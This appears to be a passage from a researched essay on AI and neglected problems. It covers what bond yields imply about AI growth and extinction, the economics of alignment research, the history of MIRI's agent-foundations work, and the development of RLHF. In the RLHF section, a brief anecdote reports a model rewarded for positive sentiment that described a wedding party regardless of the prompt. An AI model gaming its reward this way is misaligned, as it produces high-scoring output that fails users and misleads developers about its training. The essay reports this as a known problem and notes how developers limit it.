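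Inequality may be the most troublesome exception. If AI enriches only a few people, everybody else still has reason to save. The authors answered that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices and that growth of 30% could hardly leave most people out. Economists have since found that AI's effect on interest rates depends heavily on the model. Maresca (2025) predicted that households would compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrived, which would put significant upward pressure on rates. In a different model a year later, Maresca found that AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If one economist can derive both results from reasonable assumptions, low rates don't show how much growth investors expect.

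### Bond yields around new models

A more direct test is how bonds respond to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields, the yearly returns buyers get by holding bonds until they mature. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

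Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of explosive growth or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance would produce such a result. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that it would do so about 4% of the time for changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. Over 30 days either side, the figure was 13%, so the evidence for a longer effect is weak.

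They also separated good news about AI progress from bad. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved earlier. Falls that large occurred around random dates less than 1% of the time over the shorter period and 4% over the longer one.

It is hard to say what investors were thinking. In a simple version of the standard model, each release would have cut expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. If all 30 cuts had been permanent, investors would have lowered their growth forecast by 1.5 points in three years, which is hard to believe. Less fear of extinction can't be the full explanation either. Extinction would make both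 ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, so its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices, but that ratio changed for the longer bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations in which investors do expect AI to speed up growth. The gains might go to rich people who save most of their income, or higher tax revenue might make government debt safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a puzzle by finding that yields rose around releases of open models, which anybody can download, and fell around releases of closed ones.

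The first version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered "No". The latest version concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously. The results support a position in between, since AI news seems to move bond prices, but in the opposite direction to the one the original argument predicts.

### Yields and share prices in 2026

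On 31 March 2026 the US 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, as Halperin noted in an interview (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). It had risen by about 1.15 percentage points since the end of 2022. In the 2023 model, a rise of that size would occur if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043.

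Halperin instead thinks that central banks fighting inflation probably caused most of the increase since the pandemic, and that technology companies' borrowing for data centres has probably added to it. He still thinks the rate shows that markets do not expect 30% or even 10% growth any time soon, but he would find it hard to tell from rates whether they expect 5%. A rate of 2.75% also can't show whether investors fear extinction, because it is easy to explain without that fear.

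People often look at AI companies' share prices instead. These can show whether investors expect the companies to make large profits, but they are a poor guide to how AI will change the world. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow and colleagues point out that growth and extinction, which both raise interest rates, can pull share prices in opposite directions. A simple calculation shows how. A share whose yearly dividend *D* grows at the same rate as the economy is worth *D*/(*r* − *g*). Substituting the formula for *r* gives

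price = *D*/(ρ + δ + (γ − 1)*g*)

If γ is 1, growth doesn't affect the share's price, because the higher interest rate at which investors discount future dividends exactly offsets the increase in those dividends. With ρ at 1%, the share is worth 100 times its dividend if there is no risk of extinction and about 17 times if the risk is 5% a year. If γ is 2 and there is no risk of extinction, raising growth from 2% to 10% lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to 9. Real investors also demand extra return for risk, so these multiples are only illustrations.

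An individual AI company can do much better than the economy, but a government might seize its profits, or the winner might be a private company whose shares nobody can buy on an exchange. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement around model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies.

Companies' spending gives a more optimistic picture than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest about twice that in 2026. They also report that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer that the firms expect high but very uncertain economic growth. The people who run these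 firms may be more optimistic than bond investors, or the two groups could agree, since uncertainty about growth helps keep interest rates down.

### Why traders might leave a wrong price alone

Many readers of the 2023 post thought investors had no opinion on transformative AI. One wrote that bond traders had not estimated its probability, and that a price cannot reflect knowledge that nobody has traded on. Someone who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund agreed that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a surge in growth. He added that these markets rarely account for events more than a year or two ahead, and that the US central bank would push rates back down if they rose too early.

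The authors replied that anyone who expects to beat a market thinks they have noticed something others have missed, so the objection would rule out every such bet. They also named investors who had thought about advanced AI, including Masayoshi Son, who had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the idea that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. This shows that some rich people held the view, but not that they were trading bonds on it. The objection had become less convincing by 2026, because the bond manager PIMCO had published *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, which argues that AI may lower interest rates in the medium term even if it eventually speeds up growth. PIMCO has clearly considered the question, though its conclusion is convenient for a company that sells bond funds, which would gain from falling rates.

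Yudkowsky raised a different problem in the discussion under *AGI and the EMH*. A trader who bets on human extinction would die if he were right and lose his job if he were wrong. Even someone who knew that everyone would die in 2030 could profit beforehand only if other investors came to agree. Yudkowsky doubted that they would, since people rarely agree about a disaster until it has happened.

The paper's answer was that people who expect extinction can benefit even if the market never agrees with them, because they can borrow at today's low rates, spend the money now and never have to repay it. This is sound for an individual, but it does little to correct interest rates. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* points out that investors who expect AI soon will spend more on themselves, which hardly affects a market worth trillions. As with Yudkowsky's overpriced houses,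 people can know that a price is wrong without being able to correct it. Interest rates are therefore poor evidence about the chance of extinction.

Interest rates are better evidence about growth than about extinction, because an investor who foresees an economic boom will be alive to profit from it. The profits could also be very large. Chow and colleagues estimated that privately held US government bonds were worth $17 trillion and would lose about 12% of their value if real rates rose by 3 percentage points. For long-term bonds alone, they estimated that around $1 trillion was at stake.

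But the bet may take many years to pay off, and somebody who bets with borrowed money can go broke while waiting. It can also pay off because rates rise for reasons unrelated to AI. A fund that holds very long inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise. Someone who bet against such a fund at the end of 2022 would have been ahead by about 23% in March 2026, before costs, whatever caused rates to rise.

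Even an investor who foresees an event may not foresee its effect on interest rates. Yudkowsky's example was Covid. Wei Dai reported large profits from options that gained value as the pandemic frightened investors, a fairly predictable reaction. But Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had predicted a market crash followed by a rapid recovery and then high inflation. "AGI and the EMH" made confident claims about how rates would respond to AI, and the fall in yields around new models suggests that Yudkowsky was right to doubt them.

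### A correct price would not pay for the research

If investors priced AI correctly, including a 5% yearly chance of extinction, long-term real interest rates would be about 8%, and readers of the financial news would know that investors were frightened. That still wouldn't give anyone a reason to pay for alignment research.

Much of that research is a public good, so whoever pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. If a finding costs $10 million and is worth $1 billion to the world, a company that pays for it and receives 0.5% of the benefit gets back $5 million. The company loses $5 million on research worth a hundred times its cost. Traders cannot fix this, because alignment research has no price for them to bid up, and shares in a company that funds it should fall slightly.

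Prices can therefore be efficient even when the research goes undone, since whoever did it would have to share the benefits with the whole world. High interest rates might even make the problem worse. At a rate of 3%, a private investor values $1 billion in 20 years at about $554 million today. At 8%, the figure falls to about $215 million. If investors correctly feared extinction, the resulting higher rates would make slow research look like a worse investment.

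Sceptics can reply that AI companies and their insurers would pay for safety if the danger were real. This is partly true of companies. A company worth $1 trillion with a 1% chance of being destroyed by its own AI should be willing to spend up to $10 billion to remove that risk. That would fund a lot of research, and companies do pay for safety work that makes their products better.

But the company counts only its own losses, and the deaths of eight billion people would be a far larger loss than $1 trillion. It also can't remove the danger alone. If six companies are equally likely to cause the disaster and one makes its system safe, five-sixths of the risk remains. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model such competition in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, when the market is above a certain size, companies race to build AGI even though they expect achieving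 it to leave them worse off. The result is theoretical, but it shows why a company's willingness to go ahead is weak evidence that the danger is small.

Insurers have an incentive to reduce the risk of disasters smaller than extinction. If an insurer covers $1 billion of damage from an AI accident that has a 1% chance of happening, it needs to charge at least $10 million. A company that halves the chance could ask for $5 million off, and might spend some of that on safety. After extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one, so an insurer has no reason to charge for that risk, however likely it is. We therefore can't use the absence of expensive extinction insurance to estimate the risk.

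The public-good argument supports the second of the six conditions, that something systematic causes the neglect. It applies most strongly to research that protects everyone from a failure too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Donors and governments can also fund public goods, so the argument doesn't show how much research is missing.

On the condition about resources, Chow and colleagues suggested that people who think the market is wrong about AI could borrow at low rates and spend the money on AI safety. They could also bet on rising rates, as Christiano had publicly said he was doing. A safety group that is right about growth could fund its research with the profits from that bet. A group like MIRI, which mainly expects extinction, would have to rely on loans, and few lenders would give a small charity 30 years of credit if they knew that was why it was borrowing.

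## MIRI's mathematical research programme, 2013 to 2024

From 2013, MIRI spent its donors' money mainly on mathematics that it expected universities and companies to leave undone, which makes the programme the most direct test of the civilizational inadequacy argument. When donors questioned the staff in October 2016, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said one of MIRI's main contributions was research on safe, highly capable AI that academia and industry would not produce by default. Nate Soares, then executive director, said he would consider MIRI less important if outsiders turned out to be filling those gaps.

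### A theory of ideal agents

In the programme, which MIRI called "agent foundations", researchers wanted a theory of how an agent should reason and make decisions that would still hold if the agent were much more capable than its designers. Yudkowsky compared the missing theory to Newtonian mechanics, which engineers need before they can aim a rocket at the moon. Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, explained that they worried less about whether a design was practical than about how to get a good outcome in principle, even with unlimited computing power.

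AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power, was the closest thing to such a theory. It places the agent outside its world, like a person playing a video game, so it can't describe an agent that might damage or rewrite its own hardware. Soares listed five open problems: reasoning well about unproved mathematics, identifying the best available decision, learning about a world from inside it, making an agent's goals refer to real things, and reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

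In 2015 he set MIRI the goal of developing, by 2020, a version of AIXI that is part of its world. He called this goal very ambitious, and said he would also be thrilled by serious progress on any of the five problems within five years. Unlike Yudkowsky's 2013 plan, these dated goals gave donors something to check.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

An AI that designs a better AI has to decide whether to trust it. In 2013, Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such trust. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms and rules T, that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that would follow the same policy and also use T. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor is meant to find actions that the first AI would not have found. It therefore needs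 a general argument that the successor will do only what T proves safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that whatever the successor does will therefore be safe.

The AI can't prove the middle step. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T includes basic arithmetic and proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. Let P be the claim that a certain action is safe. The AI can commit to accepting the successor's proof of P only if it could have proved P itself, in which case it didn't need to delegate the proof.

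Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Adding the axiom that P is false to T gives a new system. The new system can prove that T does not prove P, because if T did, P would be true. It can also prove that if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction. The new system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that "P is false" contradicts T, so T proves P.

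The AI can trust a successor that uses weaker rules. If it uses T plus an axiom saying that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can't approve another like itself. An AI that starts with 100 layers of such axioms runs out of them after 100 successors, although each successor was supposed to be an improvement.

MIRI's researchers found several partial solutions to the obstacle but no general one. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented one in a proof-checking program in 2015. The program accepted the principle that whatever it proves is true, but only with a strong extra assumption about infinite sets. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues had proved a related result, that a system can assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it allows some margin of error, however small. They showed that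 such probabilities exist but gave no way to calculate them. A logic professor later told Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, that this result should be in every logic textbook.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each can be written to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. The programs' own rules of proof can establish that fact, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists and both cooperate. Game theorists who study such programs have built on the result.

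AI developers have had less reason to use this work. The leading systems of 2026 do not choose their actions by proving theorems about them, so the obstacle does not arise in this form.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory is of little use for unproved mathematics because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. A reasoner who knows how to calculate π would already have to know its 10³⁰th digit. In practice, a sensible person would give that digit a 10% chance of being a 7 and revise that probability after calculating the digit.

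Scott Garrabrant, who had recently joined MIRI, was walking to work when he thought of a way to formalise this. He and four colleagues published it in September 2016 as logical induction. Their reasoner works like a market. Each day it sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements, and a share pays $1 if its statement is true. Simple computer programs, called traders, buy and sell at those prices, and each must be able to choose its trades reasonably quickly. The prices are good enough if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

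Suppose the market prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for one distant digit after another. About one digit in ten should be a 7, so a trader who buys 1,000 of these shares pays $50 and collects about $100 once somebody has calculated the digits. The trader could repeat this forever and make unlimited profits, so the prices have to settle near 10 cents unless some quick method predicts the digits better. Similarly, suppose a quick program lists true statements whose proofs get longer and longer. If the market kept pricing them at 60 cents, a trader could buy them all and gain 40 cents on each. Their prices therefore have to approach $1, even though nobody has yet found the proofs.

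Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate such prices. Their algorithm adds more traders to its list every day, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the combined trades can make almost no money, whatever turns out to be true. They also proved that the prices settle in the long run and become consistent with one another. A reasoner of this kind trusts its future self to some extent, in that if it expects to be confident of a statement later, it is already fairly confident now. This avoids part of Löb's obstacle because the reasoner relies on probabilities rather than proof.

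The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to run on interesting problems. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so the probability it assigns to a particular statement could be badly wrong for an extremely long time. And the theory covers only what an agent should believe, so it doesn't specify when the agent should build a successor.

Soares counted logical induction as serious progress on two or perhaps three of his five problems, and Aaronson, the computer scientist who reviewed Yudkowsky's book, thought it important. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer based a theory of decisions on the same idea. But one early contributor to agent foundations, whose work led to the result on cooperating programs, sees little connection between the field and the AI systems companies are now developing. He calls it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

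### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

In 2016 Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, tried to assess the quality of this research by examining five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff so that it could judge what another hire would add. This also left out older joint work by Christiano, who was by then an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

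Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the neural network researcher Christopher Olah reviewed four of the papers, with two advisers reviewing each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Logical induction was not yet written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research agenda and whether it could make advanced AI safer.

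The reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception, since its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the output as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought that a supervised student would get substantially more done.

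Most of them also did not think that solving the problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

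Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's communications, replied that the low marks came mainly from two papers with easy proofs, one of which had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive part was finding the right question. He added that the review had left out the only paper MIRI had sent that was meant for an academic audience, and that a leading conference had accepted it. Both points have some merit, but they concern the quality of the papers more than their usefulness for AI.

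MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. If so, the review was weak evidence against MIRI. But MIRI then had no way to convince outsiders that it was making progress, and Open Philanthropy could not think of a better test.

Lewis, who defended epistemic modesty, doubted that experts needed so much help to see the value of good research. He bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

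Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the following year. It rejected a larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. The grant was partly a hedge, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work and other funders were unlikely to support it. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and for the time its staff had spent on the review. MIRI announced the grant as its largest so far and hoped to double its research team again (MIRI 2016). At the time it had seven research staff, seven research contractors and a budget of about $1.75 million, up from $950,000 in 2014.

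### The larger grant of 2017

Lewis lost his bet a year later, after Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. Shulman had Lewis pay the winnings to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that Open Philanthropy would increase its support further only if MIRI raised enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share to half.

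One enthusiastic review is limited evidence, especially if the funder had been looking for one. If each of 20 experts had a 5% chance of being excited about a worthless result, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast would be 64%. Its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit, so the larger grant doesn't show that MIRI had made the progress that the 2016 reviewers had missed.

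In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years, seeing much the same advantages and drawbacks as before, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million. Together with the first two grants, these brought its general support for MIRI to about $14.6 million in five years.

### From private research to public warnings

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default, mainly to avoid helping others build dangerous AI sooner. The change applied mostly to research MIRI had begun in 2017, which involved more programming. Garrabrant's group continued to publish its mathematics.

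Two years later MIRI reported that the newer research had made limited progress and that its leaders were searching for more promising paths. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, later described a push in 2020 and 2021 as an ambitious project involving many people that produced essentially nothing, though he still thought it had been the right bet.

Yudkowsky had become very pessimistic by then. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he said that nearly everyone in AI safety was avoiding the hard problems because people like projects that they know will succeed and lead to a paper. He had made the same criticism of academia. He praised a few people, including Christiano, whose ideas he thought were wrong but at least fundamental, and he expected that more money would mostly produce more poor work. His own few remaining ideas needed a large, secret machine-learning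 project staffed by people he trusted, and he didn't know how to set one up.

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that humanity would not. He suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved the odds of survival, with doubling them from one in a million to two in a million counting as much as doubling them from one in ten to two in ten.

By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The agent foundations team left the institute later that year. Soares and Yudkowsky made the case for a halt to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

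### Why the programme fell short

Nobody had built Soares's version of AIXI by 2020, and MIRI does not claim to have solved alignment. People disagree about why.

Yudkowsky thinks the problem was too hard for the people and time available. He argued in 2022 that nobody could have known this before trying, and that never trying would have been sadder. The record partly supports him. Within three years of the programme's start, a handful of researchers made real progress on reasoning about unproved mathematics, but they made much less on how an agent should act. Some critics think intelligence is too messy for any theory as neat as physics. Ngo replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. But his examples are fields in which somebody found a simple theory, so they don't show how often the search succeeds.

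The approach may also have been wrong for the deep-learning systems that companies later built, as Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned. Yudkowsky admitted in 2021 that he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how simple the design of such systems could be. MIRI had partly prepared for them in 2016, when Taylor began a second research agenda that assumed AI might arrive soon and look much like existing machine learning. But she left the following year.

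MIRI's defenders say that its case never depended on how people would build AI. Sabien argues that a system nobody understands is even harder to make safe than one that programmers wrote by hand. On this view, the work on neural networks that critics wanted from MIRI could make progress but couldn't solve the problem. That may be right about how hard alignment is, but Soares had hoped in 2016 that MIRI's ideas would lead developers to choose more understandable designs. Developers didn't choose them, so even a correct theory of such designs would have had few users.

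Ngo partly blames funders. He thinks MIRI saw the danger so early that Open Philanthropy should have given it more money than it could use. By his count, MIRI received less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2017, while OpenAI received $30 million. Ngo now works on agent foundations and concedes that this gives him an interest in the question.

A shortage of money probably slowed MIRI down before 2017. But the larger grant that Open Philanthropy rejected in 2016 would have increased the research staff only from seven to between 11 and 13. Funding then grew greatly, and the newer research still failed. If a lack of people was the main problem, MIRI would have needed many more than any funder was considering.

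Secrecy can't explain the limits of MIRI's published work, which outsiders could read and criticise. It may have made the newer research worse, because nobody outside MIRI could point out mistakes. Still, given Wei Dai's fear of false confidence, MIRI's leaders deserve credit for noticing the lack of progress themselves and saying so within about three years. Secrecy mainly harmed outsiders, who could not learn from the failure. When a potential donor asked which projects had succeeded or failed and what they had cost, Sabien gave a few examples but no costs, and said he couldn't draw analogies that would help an outsider judge future projects.

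The mismatch with deep learning has the best evidence of these explanations, because the advisers described it before it happened, and difficulty has the next best. Both affect whether a few people could make progress that others would use, which neglect alone doesn't guarantee.

The programme also casts some doubt on whether poor incentives explain the neglect of agent foundations. Once AI safety had money and prestige, many researchers moved into it, but most worked on other problems. Either they judged MIRI's problems unpromising, or the new funders rewarded other work. Ngo believes the funders were at fault, and he has some evidence. Dewey's reasons for limiting MIRI's funding in 2017 included the lack of support for agent foundations among AI researchers, most of whom, in Ngo's view, did not yet take the risk seriously. But Dewey had also spent 100 hours on the agenda, so he was not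 relying only on others' opinions.

### Did it fail harmlessly?

In 2026 Ngo published a history of AI alignment. It praised MIRI's circle for its early clarity and criticised the field for giving up the search for deep theory. Wei Dai objected that this supposed clarity had included the plan to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that attempt.

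Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai could find no clear retraction of it, and he recalled Taylor telling him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. He also noted that by 2016 MIRI was shifting its goal from a Friendly AI to a more limited one, which would carry out a single task important enough to change the world's prospects. The strongest evidence is Wei Dai's memory of a conversation, so it doesn't settle what MIRI would have done with more money.

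Ngo's main defence was that the plan failed safely. MIRI meant to understand agents before building one, so when it couldn't, it had not built a dangerous machine or put computing power into systems it didn't understand. If it had succeeded, he argued, its researchers would have understood the situation much better and could have made a new plan.

This is a fair defence of the mathematics, which cost some millions of dollars and gave little help to anyone building AI, but a weaker defence of the whole plan. The danger Wei Dai described would have come when the team built its AI. MIRI never got that far, so its harmless failure is little evidence of how safe the later steps would have been.

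MIRI also had effects beyond its mathematics. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Before the programme began, Yudkowsky had introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Thiel, whose fund invested in the company. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to Thiel, though another partner was mainly responsible for the investment. The introduction probably did more to speed up AI than any of MIRI's theorems, although DeepMind might well have found money elsewhere.

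Ngo blames other alignment researchers far more than he blames MIRI. In *What just happened?* he argues that those who worked on practical methods helped the three leading companies advance towards general AI in the name of safety. Their research was useful because it applied to the systems the companies were building. MIRI's mathematics did not apply to those systems, which limited both the harm and the good it could do.

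## Training models on human preferences

While MIRI's researchers studied ideal agents, Paul Christiano worked on how to train existing AI systems to behave in ways that people could recognise as good but could not define or demonstrate. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls first writing in 2015 about training AI on people's judgements of its actions. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought this was impractical because human judgements cost too much. He started full time at OpenAI in 2017 and helped turn the idea into a working technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

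Companies later adopted RLHF because it improved their products. So people who worried about advanced AI had developed something industry wanted, which makes it hard to say how neglected the problem was.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. This doesn't make it useful, because most of that text doesn't resemble a helpful answer. Developers usually train it next on good answers people have written, and then continue in three steps.

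1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person says which is better.
2. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
3. The main model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

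The reward model is there to save labour, since the third step needs far more scores than people have time to give.

Suppose the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*. Its predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, this comes to 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way. If the person chooses A, training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, training narrows it about 2.7 times as strongly, because the prediction was further off.

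A model can also get high scores in ways nobody wanted. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers move away from those it gave before the third step.

### From a backflip to InstructGPT

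Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip. The researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

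They also hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. With 700 comparisons, the method did nearly as well on standard robot tasks as ordinary training with the true score. Atari games needed about 5,500. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one game cost about $25, so human judgement was now affordable.

The idea was older. Christiano and colleagues cite about ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, the first from 2011, and acknowledge that they followed the same basic approach as one group's work from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

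OpenAI then applied the method to language. Geoffrey Irving started a team for this in 2018, Christiano later took it over, and some of its members began preparing the results for use in products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting family of models, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time, so each ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

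The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. On tasks that required using only a given text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it was no less biased than GPT-3.

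The extra training also took little computing, about 65 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, or less than 2%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was then a better investment than training larger ones. They also worried that companies might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning any loss of ability that comes with making a model safer. They removed most of this loss for RLHF.

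Companies still use versions of these steps in 2026, but human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains ChatGPT's models on ideal answers, some written by people and some by other models. The company then rewards the models for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules and popular with users. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers, so those rewards don't depend on a rater's taste.

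### Would companies have found it anyway?

Christiano published his assessment two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when critics were blaming RLHF for speeding up the AI race. He wrote that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, and that developing it earlier was valuable because researchers could then start on harder problems. It is hard to interest people in fixing the faults of a technique that nobody has built. Many proposals for aligning more capable systems also use parts of RLHF, such as learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive.

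Oliver Habryka, his main critic in the post's comments, thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. He also thought people were defending the research in two incompatible ways. When they explained why it was worth doing, they said it might not happen without them, but when critics called it harmful, they said it would have happened anyway.

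Christiano's position is consistent, because an earlier start can matter even if the technique is inevitable. But the benefit depends on what researchers did with the extra time. He had hoped to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and to splitting hard questions into parts that people can check. These methods worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size, and he admitted underestimating the model size they needed by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument that he hadn't had much impact, since he could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

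Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano put more weight on the convenient chat window and a better underlying model, and thought that training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect. The InstructGPT results give each of them some support. Training on sample answers alone clearly improved on GPT-3, but the contractors preferred the full method's answers to that simpler version's about 73% of the time. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly in public and which one commenter guessed had been trained without RLHF. Another participant blamed poor training data, which was also a guess.

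Habryka and Christiano differed less in their estimates of the harm than in their arguments. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was then willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Nobody has a reliable way to check any of these numbers.

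Companies would very likely have developed RLHF without Christiano's group. The basic idea was already in the academic literature, other researchers had used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems by 2019, and the commercial value became obvious once language models were good enough to sell. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, so OpenAI was not the only company that knew how to do it. Nobody else had made RLHF work at that scale by 2017, so the group probably did bring it forward, but it is unclear by how much.

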